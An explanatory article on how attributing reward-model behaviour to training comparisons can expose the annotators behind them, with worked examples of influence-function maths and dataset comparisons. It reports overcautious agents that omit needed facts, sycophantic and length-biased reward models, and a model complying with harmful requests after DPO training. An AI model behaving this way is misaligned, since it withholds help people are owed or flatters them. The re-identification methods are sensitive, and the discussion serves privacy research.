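# Privacy risks to human annotators when reward models are audited with attribution tools

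## How human judgements train a reward model, and what is kept about the people who give them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses by how much people would like them. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, called an annotator, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the model can predict which of two responses people would prefer, even if nobody has compared them. Developers then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators usually work for pay, often through a vendor or a crowdwork platform.

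Reward models also learn preferences their developers didn't want, such as favouring long answers. A reward model audit examines what a model rewards and why. To investigate why, auditors can use attribution tools. These give each comparison in the training data an attribution score, which estimates how much that comparison changed a chosen behaviour of the model. Influence functions, a widely used method, estimate this without retraining the model. Because an annotator made each comparison, a list of the comparisons behind a behaviour is also indirectly a list of annotators, some of whom judged responses about abortion or immigration.

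Developers still need these people because many tasks have no answer that a program can check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of writing an engaging story, whose pace and plot no rule can easily verify. The paper also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though these companies had access to the strongest language models.

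### One comparison, from the screen to the model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* describes a public dataset of 40,476 compared pairs of responses from the chip maker NVIDIA. The dataset's web page, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, shows a few records in full. In one, a user asks for a JavaScript program that scrambles a line of text by reversing the words, reversing the letters and inserting extra ones. Two language models each wrote a response. Annotators compared the responses on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better) and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The record holds three scores: −1, −3 and −2. The annotator who gave −1 wrote that Response 1 "needs some improvements but is closer to the expected result".

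Each of those judgements is a feedback item, consisting of a prompt, two responses and one annotator's choice between them. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result, which gives −2 here. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* contains the function that prepares the record for one kind of training. Because −2 is negative, the function labels Response 1 "chosen" and Response 2 "rejected". It passes on the prompt and the two responses, and drops the rationales, the individual scores and the strength of the preference. Three people's judgements therefore become one training example, and an attribution score for that example can't be used to distinguish between them. If a fourth annotator disagreed sharply with the rest, their judgement was dropped before averaging and did not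 affect the model.

The usual reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. To learn from a choice, it needs a rule that connects numbers to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

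The training loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the model already scores Response 1 two points above Response 2. It then predicts Response 1 with probability 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If the annotators had chosen Response 2, the loss would be 2.13. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, and the push on the score gap has size $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability of the observed choice. The push is 0.12 for the expected choice and 0.88 for the unexpected one, about seven times as large. All else equal, an annotator who often disagrees with the majority supplies the items that push hardest on the model, at least until the model has fitted them. Attribution methods use these same pushes.

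Once the reward model is trained, it scores responses in place of the annotators. The language model writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice, limits how far one update can shift the language model's probabilities, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to how much more likely each response has become than under the starting model. NVIDIA's function prepares its records for DPO.

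Some newer reward models take annotators' words directly as input, which matters for privacy. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained small AI agents to judge which personal details belong in an email or a message, and tried two sources of reward. The first was a generative reward model, a language model trained on the annotators' labels that writes out a verdict on each pair of responses. The second was a language model without that training, which was given the annotators' labels and written rationales for the same prompt each time it scored a response. This second design keeps the annotators' words verbatim in the model's input, and in any log of it, instead of using them to train the model's weights.

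### What the records hold

Besides the annotator's choice, a feedback record can include a pseudonymous ID (a code that links one annotator's items without giving a name), time stamps, a free-text rationale, survey answers, and demographic fields. The ID is usually tied to an account with the vendor or platform, which has to know whom to pay.

Public datasets differ widely in how much of this they release. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, to study how preferences vary between people, and released nearly everything except names. They recruited 1,500 people through the crowdwork platform Prolific and had them converse with 21 language models, often on values or controversial subjects, and score the responses. Each participant has a user ID, which the researchers derived from the Prolific worker ID, linking every conversation to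 a survey row with the person's age, gender, marital status, religion, ethnicity, country of birth and a short self-description of their values. Some of these groups are tiny, such as the eight participants categorised as Indigenous or First Peoples. The 8,011 conversations have 7,820 distinct completion times, so a time stamp alone usually identifies a single conversation.

Kirk and colleagues ran software that looks for phone numbers and email addresses, read all 167 human-written texts that it flagged, and found no personal information. Their terms of use also forbid attempts to identify participants. But the software won't catch a self-description that a colleague would recognise, and the researchers say that a risk of de-anonymisation remains. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, brought back 530 of the original 1,500 participants, so despite the codes somebody could still reach them,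 whether through a stored key or through the platform.

Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), is larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. It too separates the data by annotator, because it is meant partly for research on personalisation, which needs many choices from the same person. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. Zhang and colleagues mention another dataset with several annotators per conversation, DICES, but it covers safety evaluation rather than general preference.

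By contrast, the sample records that NVIDIA prints for HelpSteer3 contain no annotator ID, time stamp or demographic field. Over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions contributed to the dataset. A reader can see that three people judged the JavaScript program, but cannot tell whether one of them also judged the next record.

| Dataset | Annotators | What each one contributed | Does the release link one person's items? | Personal details |
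|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, through Prolific | Scores from 1 to 100, free-text feedback, survey answers | Yes, by user ID | Age, gender, religion, ethnicity, country and more, for each person |
| Community Alignment | 3,603, through a data-labelling platform | Best of four responses; explanations for 44% of comparisons | Yes, data separated by annotator | Age, gender and ethnicity, used to balance a subset of 2,215 people |
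| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400, through Scale AI and Translated | Score from −3 to 3 with a short rationale | No | None in the sample records |
| PrivacyAlign | 599, through Prolific | Preference, labels for leaks and omissions, rationale | The paper does not specify | Entry criteria for the whole pool: a degree, fluent English, age 21 or over |

Published data are a poor guide to what an auditor sees, however, because an internal audit normally starts from the unpublished data, which almost always contain an annotator ID, if only for quality control. For PrivacyAlign, two to six annotators judged each training prompt. Tamber and colleagues tracked how long annotators took, reviewed those who wrote poor rationales, and removed confirmed low-quality annotators along with everything they had submitted. These steps require a code that links each annotator's submissions.

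Researchers can collect comparisons and keep much less data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) stored typed queries, choices and time stamps under a random code for each session, and put the Prolific IDs in a separate file with no key linking the two. Its conclusion that nobody can re-identify the released data is too strong, because the data still include the typed text and time stamps, and Prolific presumably has its own log of who submitted when. Keeping no key does remove the most direct way to trace a record to a person, but it also means that a participant who later wants her answers deleted has no easy way to find them.

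The number of items per person varies just as widely, and it determines how much data an audit can gather under one annotator's code. PrivacyAlign let each annotator judge only six items. According to Zhang and colleagues, HH-RLHF, an early public preference dataset from Anthropic, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, an average of roughly 1,470 each. The public version does not separate these comparisons by annotator. If an auditor with internal records did, each annotator-level score (the combined attribution scores of all one person's items) would be based on many of that person's judgements.

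### Why auditors want the trail

PrivacyAlign also contains a fault that Tamber and colleagues traced to a training signal. Annotators had marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted information that the task needed. The researchers left the omission labels out when they trained the generative reward model, because they judged flagged omissions too sparse to learn from. Annotators had flagged omissions in only 16.7% of their labels on the training data, compared with 57.6% for leaks.

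Agents trained on this reward model leaked less often but omitted needed facts more often. With the ordinary prompt, the leak rate of the agent built on Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model from NVIDIA, fell from 56.1% to 27.8%, while its omission rate rose from 53.4% to 62.4%. Across all three agents and both prompts, omission rates ended between 59% and 70%, even though the training penalized very short responses to stop agents from protecting privacy by leaving out everything useful. Agents trained with the other reward, the judge that read the full annotations, had omission rates of 49% to 56%.

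Tamber and colleagues say only that the reward model "likely" learned to attend to leaks far more than to omissions. Their caution is right, since the two rewards differ in more than the missing labels. They could suggest this cause because they had designed the training and knew which labels they had dropped. An outside auditor who meets the same over-cautious agent has a trained model and a set of feedback items, and would need some way to trace the model's behaviour back to those items.

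Auditing preference labels sometimes raises questions about the people who gave them. In HelpSteer3, preferences on general, science and coding prompts cluster near −2 and 2, while those on multilingual prompts cluster near zero. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first group, and another vendor, Translated, supplied them for the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may train its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements, but they also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. An auditor trying to settle the question would reasonably want to group attribution scores by vendor, and probably by annotator, which would turn a study of data quality into a study of individuals.

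### Taking part, identity, and views

An annotator may want to keep three things private: that she took part, which records are hers, and what she thinks or which groups she belongs to. Each has a corresponding attack. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data, re-identification means linking a pseudonymous record to a particular person, and attribute inference means working out a trait or a view from other data. The three often occur together, but one can happen without the others.

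An employer who forbids outside work might find out that an employee was paid to take part in the PRISM study. The employer would still not know which of the 1,500 participants' records are hers, and her opinions would be as private as before.

Suppose a software engineer lists annotation work for HelpSteer3 on her public CV. A former colleague reads the published rationales and recognises her phrasing in a comment on some JavaScript. He now knows which record is hers, but learns little from it except what she thought of the code. Linking a record to a person always shows that the person took part, so identity can be revealed on its own only where participation was already known. The damage also depends on the dataset, because recognising her record in HelpSteer3 exposes only that record, while recognising one of her conversations in PRISM would expose her whole survey profile and everything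 else she wrote there.

Annotators' judgements can reveal their views even when no names are attached. In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) asked 1,645 annotators to pick the odd one out among three faces, and collected 638,180 judgements. From these choices alone, their model learned a set of weights for each annotator, which encode how much that person relies on each visual dimension when comparing faces. Several dimensions corresponded to gender, ethnicity or age. This was an image model, not a reward model, but Andrews and colleagues note that the method suits any task in which people make decisions, as long as the records link each decision to the person who made it. Someone who has the weights for one annotator code would know something about how that annotator sees other people, but not the annotator's identity.

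Recruitment records can reveal annotators' sensitive traits. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports a study with 104 annotators. The researchers recruited 52 of them for their lived experience of immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality, and all 52 confirmed that they had direct personal experience. The column that records why these people were recruited reveals the trait even to someone who has seen none of their choices.

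## Tracing a reward model's behaviour to feedback items and to annotators

The most reliable way to measure one feedback item's effect on a reward model is to delete the item, retrain the model and see what changed. Doing this for every item in a dataset of 15,000 takes 15,000 extra training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect of each deletion from the finished model, without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s for much smaller models, and most attribution tools for reward models either use them or simplify them.

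### The effect of deleting one comparison

An auditor first has to express the behaviour as a number, the target $f(\theta)$, that depends on the model's weights $\theta$. The target could be the gap between the model's scores for a long and a short answer, or the model's loss on a set of comparisons that the auditor trusts.

Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on item $i$, and suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the total loss. Now give item $i$ a little extra weight, $\varepsilon$, and minimise again:

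$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\sum_j \ell_j(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)\Big]$$

Setting $\varepsilon=-1$ deletes the item. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes, and at a minimum the gradients of all the terms add up to zero. Differentiating that condition at $\varepsilon=0$ gives the rate at which the weights move:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta), \qquad H=\sum_j \nabla^2\ell_j(\hat\theta)$$

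The matrix $H$, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the total loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights leave the minimum. Where the other items hold a weight firmly in place, the curvature is high, its inverse is small, and one deletion barely moves the weight. Extending this rate in a straight line to $\varepsilon=-1$, and multiplying by the target's own gradient, gives the attribution score:

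$$s_i = \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; f(\text{without item } i) - f(\text{with item } i)$$

For the preference loss, the item's gradient is

$$\nabla\ell_i = -(1-P_i)\,\big[\nabla r(x_i,y_{\text{chosen}})-\nabla r(x_i,y_{\text{rejected}})\big]$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, and $1-P_i$ is the push from the previous section.

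A positive $s_i$ means that deleting the item would raise the target. Many papers instead report the effect of adding weight to an item, which reverses the sign, and an auditor who mixes up sign conventions will blame the wrong annotators. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of added weight on validation loss, so a positive score marks an item that made the model worse on the validation set. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) reverses the sign again to get a "contribution score".

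The derivation assumes that $\hat\theta$ is a true minimum and that the loss curves upward around it in every direction, and neither holds for a large neural network. Li and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that the preference losses are convex, but these losses are convex in the score gap, not in the network's weights. In practice, researchers add a small constant (damping) to the curvature so that the inverse exists, then check whether the scores are useful.

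### Ten comparisons and one weight

Suppose a reward model has a single weight, $w$, which multiplies a response's length. Ten annotators each compare two responses that differ in length by one unit, so the model predicts that each annotator will pick the longer one with probability $\sigma(w)$. Eight pick the longer response and two pick the shorter. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(w)=0.8$, which gives $w=\ln 4\approx 1.386$. Let the target be $w$.

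Every item adds $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ to the curvature, so $H=1.6$. An item that agrees with the majority has gradient $-0.2$, and a dissenting item has gradient $0.8$. The predicted shifts after deletion are

$$\frac{-0.2}{1.6}=-0.125 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.8}{1.6}=+0.5$$

This model is small enough to check the estimates by retraining. Removing one agreeing item leaves seven of nine comparisons favouring length, and the exact shift is $\ln(7/2)-\ln 4=-0.134$. Removing one dissenting item leaves eight of nine, and the exact shift is $\ln 8-\ln 4=+0.693$. The estimate is close for the agreeing item but more than a quarter too small for the dissenting one.

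A dissenting item's score is four times as large in magnitude as a majority item's, only because fewer people made that choice. The ten scores sum to zero ($8\times-0.125+2\times0.5$) because the gradients cancel at the minimum. An item's score therefore depends on everyone else's choices as well as the choice it records.

### From 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes

Min and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small set of added weights. There were still 42 million of these weights, so their Hessian would be a matrix with about $1.8\times10^{15}$ entries, far too large to invert.

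DataInf, an approximation that both Min and colleagues and Li and colleagues use, avoids building the matrix. It approximates the curvature by multiplying each item's gradient $v_j$ with itself, and then averages the inverses of these simple matrices instead of inverting their average. Each inverse has a closed form:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(I-\frac{v_jv_j^\top}{\lambda+v_j^\top v_j}\Big)$$

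Here $n$ is the number of items, $\lambda$ is the damping, and $H$ is now the curvature of the average loss, a change that rescales all scores equally. Inserting this into the score leaves only dot products between pairs of gradients. Swapping the order of averaging and inverting introduces an error. In the ten-comparison model with almost no damping, the error makes every score about three times too large but keeps their ranking. With millions of weights, the distortion can differ from one direction to another, so the ranking can change too.

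Storage is the remaining obstacle, since one gradient takes 160 MB and 100,000 of them take 15.6 TB. Min and colleagues shuffle each gradient's entries, flip their signs at random, divide them into 65,536 equal bins and sum each bin. Using the same shuffle and flips for every gradient approximately preserves the dot products, because the unwanted cross terms have random signs and mostly cancel. Each gradient shrinks to 256 KB, and 100,000 of them fit in 24.4 GB. Compressing them takes 11.1 hours and computing the scores takes another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. In the sycophancy experiment described below, the compressed and uncompressed scores had a correlation of 0.93.

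Once the gradients for the feedback items are stored, each new question about the model takes little compute, because the auditor reuses them and computes gradients only for a new validation set. The stored gradients derive from annotators' choices, so they need the same protection as those choices.

### TracIn, TRAK and Shapley values

TracIn analyses the training run rather than only the finished model. When training takes a step on an item, the target changes by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the item's gradient and the target's gradient. TracIn adds up these products over saved checkpoints and needs no Hessian, which is why *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses this kind of score for PPO training. But the method ignores how strongly other data constrain the weights, and its scores depend on the checkpoints. If the ten-comparison model starts training at $w=0$,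 every item has a gradient of size 0.5 there, so dissenters and agreers count equally. The sizes reach 0.8 for dissenters and 0.2 for agreers only near the end of training.

TRAK treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, compresses each item's gradient by random projection, and calculates influence for a logistic regression on the compressed gradients. It then averages the results over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, to reduce the effect of randomness in any single run. The extra training takes a lot of compute for a large reward model, and Li and colleagues rule out methods that need retraining for this reason.

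Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. A contributor's value is the average change from adding their data, taken over every order in which the contributors could join. If two annotators share a rare view, deleting either one's data may change little because the other's remains, but Shapley values credit both. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) values nine sources of preference data this way and finds broadly similar values under three reward models. Nine sources form 512 combinations, and the method estimates how well most of them would perform instead of training a model on each. The 115 annotators of HH-RLHF would form more than $10^{34}$ combinations, so an auditor could only sample them.

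### Finding biased labels in a reward model's training data

Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and introduced biases by flipping some of the labels. They flipped 6.56% to favour the longer response in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response, the one that flattered the user or agreed too readily, in another. They trained a reward model on each version and scored every training comparison by its effect on a validation set chosen to expose the bias. The length set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the annotator had preferred the shorter response, and the sycophancy set contained 171 in which the preferred response was the less sycophantic one.

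The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped item scores above a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while detectors using the model's uncertainty or an item's distance from the validation set reached about 0.6. At equal false-positive rates, influence functions also detected more flipped items than GPT-4o, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy, and more than Gemini-1.5-Pro, by 25.6% and 11.9%. Both are 2024 models, and a current one would probably do better.

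An AUC of 0.80 is good enough to decide which items to reread first, but not to accuse anyone. In the length experiment, only about 980 of the 15,000 labels were flipped, so a threshold with a 20% false-positive rate would flag roughly 2,800 unflipped items, nearly three times the total number of flipped ones.

The result also depends on the validation set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. The AUC fell to 0.620 when the validation comparisons came from another dataset, HelpSteer2.

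Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original labels, with nothing planted. People reviewed 100 random items and the 100 that the method ranked as most harmful.

| Reviewers' judgement | 100 highest-ranked items | 100 random items |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 47 | 13 |
| Correct | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

The ranking more than tripled the share of mislabelled items, but the reviewers still agreed with the original annotator on 38 of the 100 worst-ranked items.

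Another experiment simulated coaching a labeller. Alice, an expert, has time to label only 432 comparisons, while Bob, a non-expert, labels 8,218. Both judge a response by a weighted sum of four HelpSteer2 scores, for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice puts most weight on correctness and counts verbosity slightly against a response, while one version of Bob puts about three times as much weight on complexity and on verbosity as on correctness. Influence functions sorted Bob's items into those that helped and those that hurt the reward model on Alice's comparisons, and a simple classifier used the two groups to adjust Bob's weights. Averaged over five versions of Bob, his agreement with Alice rose by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%.

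Min and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Alice and Bob are only formulas, and that both use the same scores for correctness and the other attributes. Two real people would often disagree about whether a response is correct. The classifier also works by estimating how Bob's priorities differ from Alice's, which would be sensitive information about a real employee.

Pruning has produced weaker evidence. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, deleted the 10% of items scored as most harmful, and retrained. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, but they report that the gain is not statistically significant. With 1,000 test items, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

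Researchers also compared influence functions with plain gradient similarity, which omits the curvature of the loss. The two methods largely agreed on the most harmful items, but their agreement on the most helpful ones was barely above chance. Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful items. Deleting the 30% of items it ranked most helpful reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while deleting the top 30% by influence left accuracy at about 56%. An auditor could therefore credit very different annotators with a model's strengths, depending on the method.

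Li and colleagues used attribution scores to explain changes in whole models. They adapted DataInf to the losses of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and DPO, divided each score by the largest in the dataset, and averaged the results over roughly 100,000 HH-RLHF comparisons. They note that a low average usually means a few items account for most of the change, and those few could come from a handful of people. They did not retrain models without the top-ranked items, so their evidence is that the scores match the observed trends and look sensible on selected examples.

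### Newer work on post-training data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) investigated a real fault and retrained the model. After DPO training, the open model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in the model's internal activations between complying and refusing, then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matched this average direction. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78%. The method outperformed a gradient-based one with about a tenth of the compute, although the gradient-based method did better when only a few pairs were deleted. *Concept Influence*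 (2026) likewise reports that probes of this kind perform about as well as classical influence functions and run more than ten times faster.

Twenty language models wrote the responses in this dataset. When Xiao and Aranguri removed everything from the four worst models, the harmful behaviour fell by 84%, a larger drop than they got by deleting or relabelling individual pairs. This is the closest their work comes to removing four annotators, and it suggests that tracing a fault to its sources can work better than tracing it to items. But each of these models writes in a consistent way, and people judging varied prompts are probably less consistent.

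Some faults cannot be traced to particular feedback items or annotators. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo-3-7B abandons a correct answer when the user objects. DPO training raised the rate from 12% to 32%, yet a search of the training data found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. The effect came from a small, pervasive difference between the model that wrote the chosen responses and the weaker one that wrote the rejected ones. Training on only the pairs from these two models gave a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. Deleting the pairs that a probe ranked highest, up to 60,000 of them, had little effect.

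An attribution tool would still rank feedback items for such a fault, and some annotator's items would be at the top. An auditor can test whether those items caused the behaviour by deleting them, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour goes away.

Similar doubts apply to language models generally. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or deleting data. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of their data. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the linguistic feature or fact under study.

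### Adding up scores by annotator

An auditor can score an annotator by adding up the scores for that person's judgements only if the reward model was trained on individual judgements. When the judgements are merged, as in HelpSteer3, the auditor has to divide one score among three people by some arbitrary rule.

In the ten-comparison model, suppose one annotator gave several of the items.

| Items from one annotator | Summed score | Exact shift if all are deleted |
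|---|---|---|
| Four agreeing | −0.5 | −0.693 |
| Four agreeing, one dissenting | 0 | 0 |
| Two dissenting | +1.0 | Unbounded |

The annotator with five items supplied half the data but scores zero, because their choices split four to one, as everyone else's did. For the annotator who gave both dissenting items, the sum is badly wrong. Without those items, all eight remaining comparisons favour length, so the loss keeps falling however large the weight becomes. Developers usually penalise large weights, which keeps the answer finite, but the estimate is still inaccurate. With a penalty of $0.05w^2$, the sum predicts a shift of 0.89, while the true shift is 1.88.

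Summing fails here because each score uses the curvature of the full dataset, as if all the other items stayed in place. Deleting a group also removes the curvature that its members supplied. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derive a correction for the case where the group consists of $k$ copies of one item. If each copy adds $c$ to the curvature, then with a single weight it becomes

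$$\text{corrected shift}=\frac{\text{summed score}}{1-kc/H}$$

For the two dissenting items this gives $1.0/(1-0.32/1.6)=1.25$, which is better but still finite. The denominator approaches zero when the group supplies nearly all the evidence on some question, as could happen with an annotator who is the only speaker of a language in the dataset.

The target can also cause error. If it is a curved function of the weights, as a loss is, two similar items interact even when the weights respond linearly. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of items in the group. For logistic regression, the term for two similar items changes sign depending on whether their labels match. The corrected scores followed actual retraining more closely on all six combinations of dataset and model tested, the largest being a small image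 network. The correction does not change the scores for the ten comparisons, though, because the target there is the weight itself, which has no curvature.

Summed scores have worked better on real data than these examples suggest. For each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained a logistic regression model without each group. The sums were often far from the true effects, and usually too small, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial cases in which the correlation breaks down, and could not explain why it is so much stronger on real data.

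Another test used MultiNLI, a language dataset of 392,702 examples for which real crowdworkers wrote sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral towards a given sentence. The summed attribution scores of each worker's examples had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of removing those examples and retraining. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000, and removing all of those examples made the model worse overall. Workers who improved the model on some genres often harmed it on others.

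This is the most direct evidence that annotator-level scores can work, but it comes from a simple classifier with 50.4% accuracy on a three-way task, and the workers behind its training data wrote text instead of choosing between responses. None of the reward-model experiments above grouped items by real annotators. The sums are probably least accurate for annotators with a consistent habit, whose items all push the model in the same direction. These are likely to be the annotators an auditor most wants to measure.

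An auditor also has to choose between an annotator's total attribution score and their average per item. The total estimates how the model would change without that person, and it can grow with the amount of work they did. The average shows how unusual their typical item is, but it is unreliable for someone with few items. If errors were independent, averaging would shrink them about 38-fold for the typical HH-RLHF annotator, with 1,470 comparisons, and less than 2.5-fold for a PrivacyAlign annotator with six. Errors from the training run affect many items at once, so the actual reduction is smaller.

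### Whether the same names come up twice

Influence scores can depend on chance details of training, such as the order in which the model sees the data. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the positions of two images in the order. An image got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all selected inconsistent sets of top items across runs with reshuffled data.

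Even if an item's influence could be estimated perfectly for each run, averaging across runs would hide how consistent that influence is. Suppose deleting item A improves accuracy by 0.1% every time, and deleting item B improves it by 1% in one run out of ten. On average they are equally harmful, but deleting A is certain to help in a single retraining, while deleting B usually makes no difference. Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily someone could tell models trained with an item from models trained without it, a test they borrow from privacy auditing.

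Larger models have shown similar instability. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tried to trace a learned behaviour to particular outputs a model had produced during reinforcement learning. Three runs with identical settings each led to a different conclusion about which kind of gradient score worked. In one run, using a fresh batch of outputs from the same trained model lowered the AUC from 0.624 to 0.526, which was indistinguishable from chance. Results also depend on the auditor's choice of test prompts. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) drew different samples of 2,000 prompts and listed the five most important model features for each. Any two lists shared only two to four features.

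Grouping attribution scores seems to make rankings slightly more stable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) ranked the synthetic training tasks of models for tabular data across random seeds and checkpoints. When scores were grouped by the mechanism that generated each task, stability rose from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions and from 0.78 to 0.84 for TRAK. Annotator-level rankings may be more stable than item-level ones for the same reason, though nobody has shown this for reward models. According to the paper, however, two methods can each be stable and still disagree.

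An auditor who plans to act on an annotator-level score should therefore compute it on several training runs. A stronger check is to retrain the model without that person's items and compare the result with a model retrained without the same number of random items. This is feasible for a few annotators, even when retraining separately for every item is not.

### High scores and mistaken annotators

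In the ten-comparison model, the two people who chose the shorter response have the largest scores. Their scores are positive, so deleting their items would make the model favour length even more. The eight people who produced the length bias have small scores of −0.125 each. An auditor who sorts the items by absolute score to find the source of the bias will therefore first find the two people who resisted it.

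A preference for length is sometimes right, since some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier experiments with two methods of reducing reward models' preference for longer responses. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer response.

When the target is a validation loss, which annotators look harmful depends on the validation set the auditor chooses. An annotator who values thorough answers will tend to score badly if the shorter response won the validation comparisons, but would look helpful if the longer response won. The score measures how much an annotator disagrees with the validation set and doesn't show whether that set is right.

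Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that preference pairs that agree strongly with the validation set are not always good training data. They split 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence score, where a high score means agreement with the validation set, and continued DPO training on each third. The middle third worked best, while the top third led the model to overfit. They attribute this to annotators' subjectivity, which makes any validation set an imperfect guide. Their experiment can't confirm that explanation, because the labels in their dataset, UltraFeedback, came from a language model. They also found that the same pair, with the same annotation, can help one model and harm another.

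## What attribution results reveal, and to whom

An auditor might score 15,000 comparisons by how much each one made a reward model favour long answers, then report the results in one of several forms. A top-ranked list shows the text of the comparisons that contributed most, often with the annotators' choices and rationales. A full list gives a score for every comparison, with or without its text. A table of annotators lists each person's total score under a pseudonymous ID. A query tool returns the comparisons that contributed to any behaviour the user defines, with no limit on the number of queries. A summary gives only totals or averages, such as how much of the length bias came from one vendor's annotators.

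What any of these reveals depends on what the reader already has. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that exploit explanations of a model's behaviour, recommend comparing the same attacker with and without the explanation:

$$\text{added leakage} = M(\text{with the explanation}) - M(\text{without it})$$

Here $M$ is any measure of the attack's success, and the attacker's background knowledge and number of queries must stay the same. Many studies change the attack procedure along with the explanation, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. Oksuz and colleagues also recommend separately identifying the person who asks for an explanation, the person whose data it concerns, and the attacker. In a reward model audit, these could be an auditor, an annotator, and someone who was forwarded the report.

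### What each reader already has

| Reader and output | What the reader already has | What the output adds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, table of annotators | All items and annotator IDs, usually without names | An estimate of how each worker shaped the model |
| Labelling vendor, table of annotators | The names and payment records behind the IDs | The same estimate, attached to a named worker |
| Outside auditor, query tool | Often only the trained model | Feedback items on any subject the auditor asks about |
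| Public, top-ranked items from a private dataset | Nothing | The items themselves, with any rationales |
| Public, full list without text from a private dataset | Nothing | Little, unless someone can match a score to an item |
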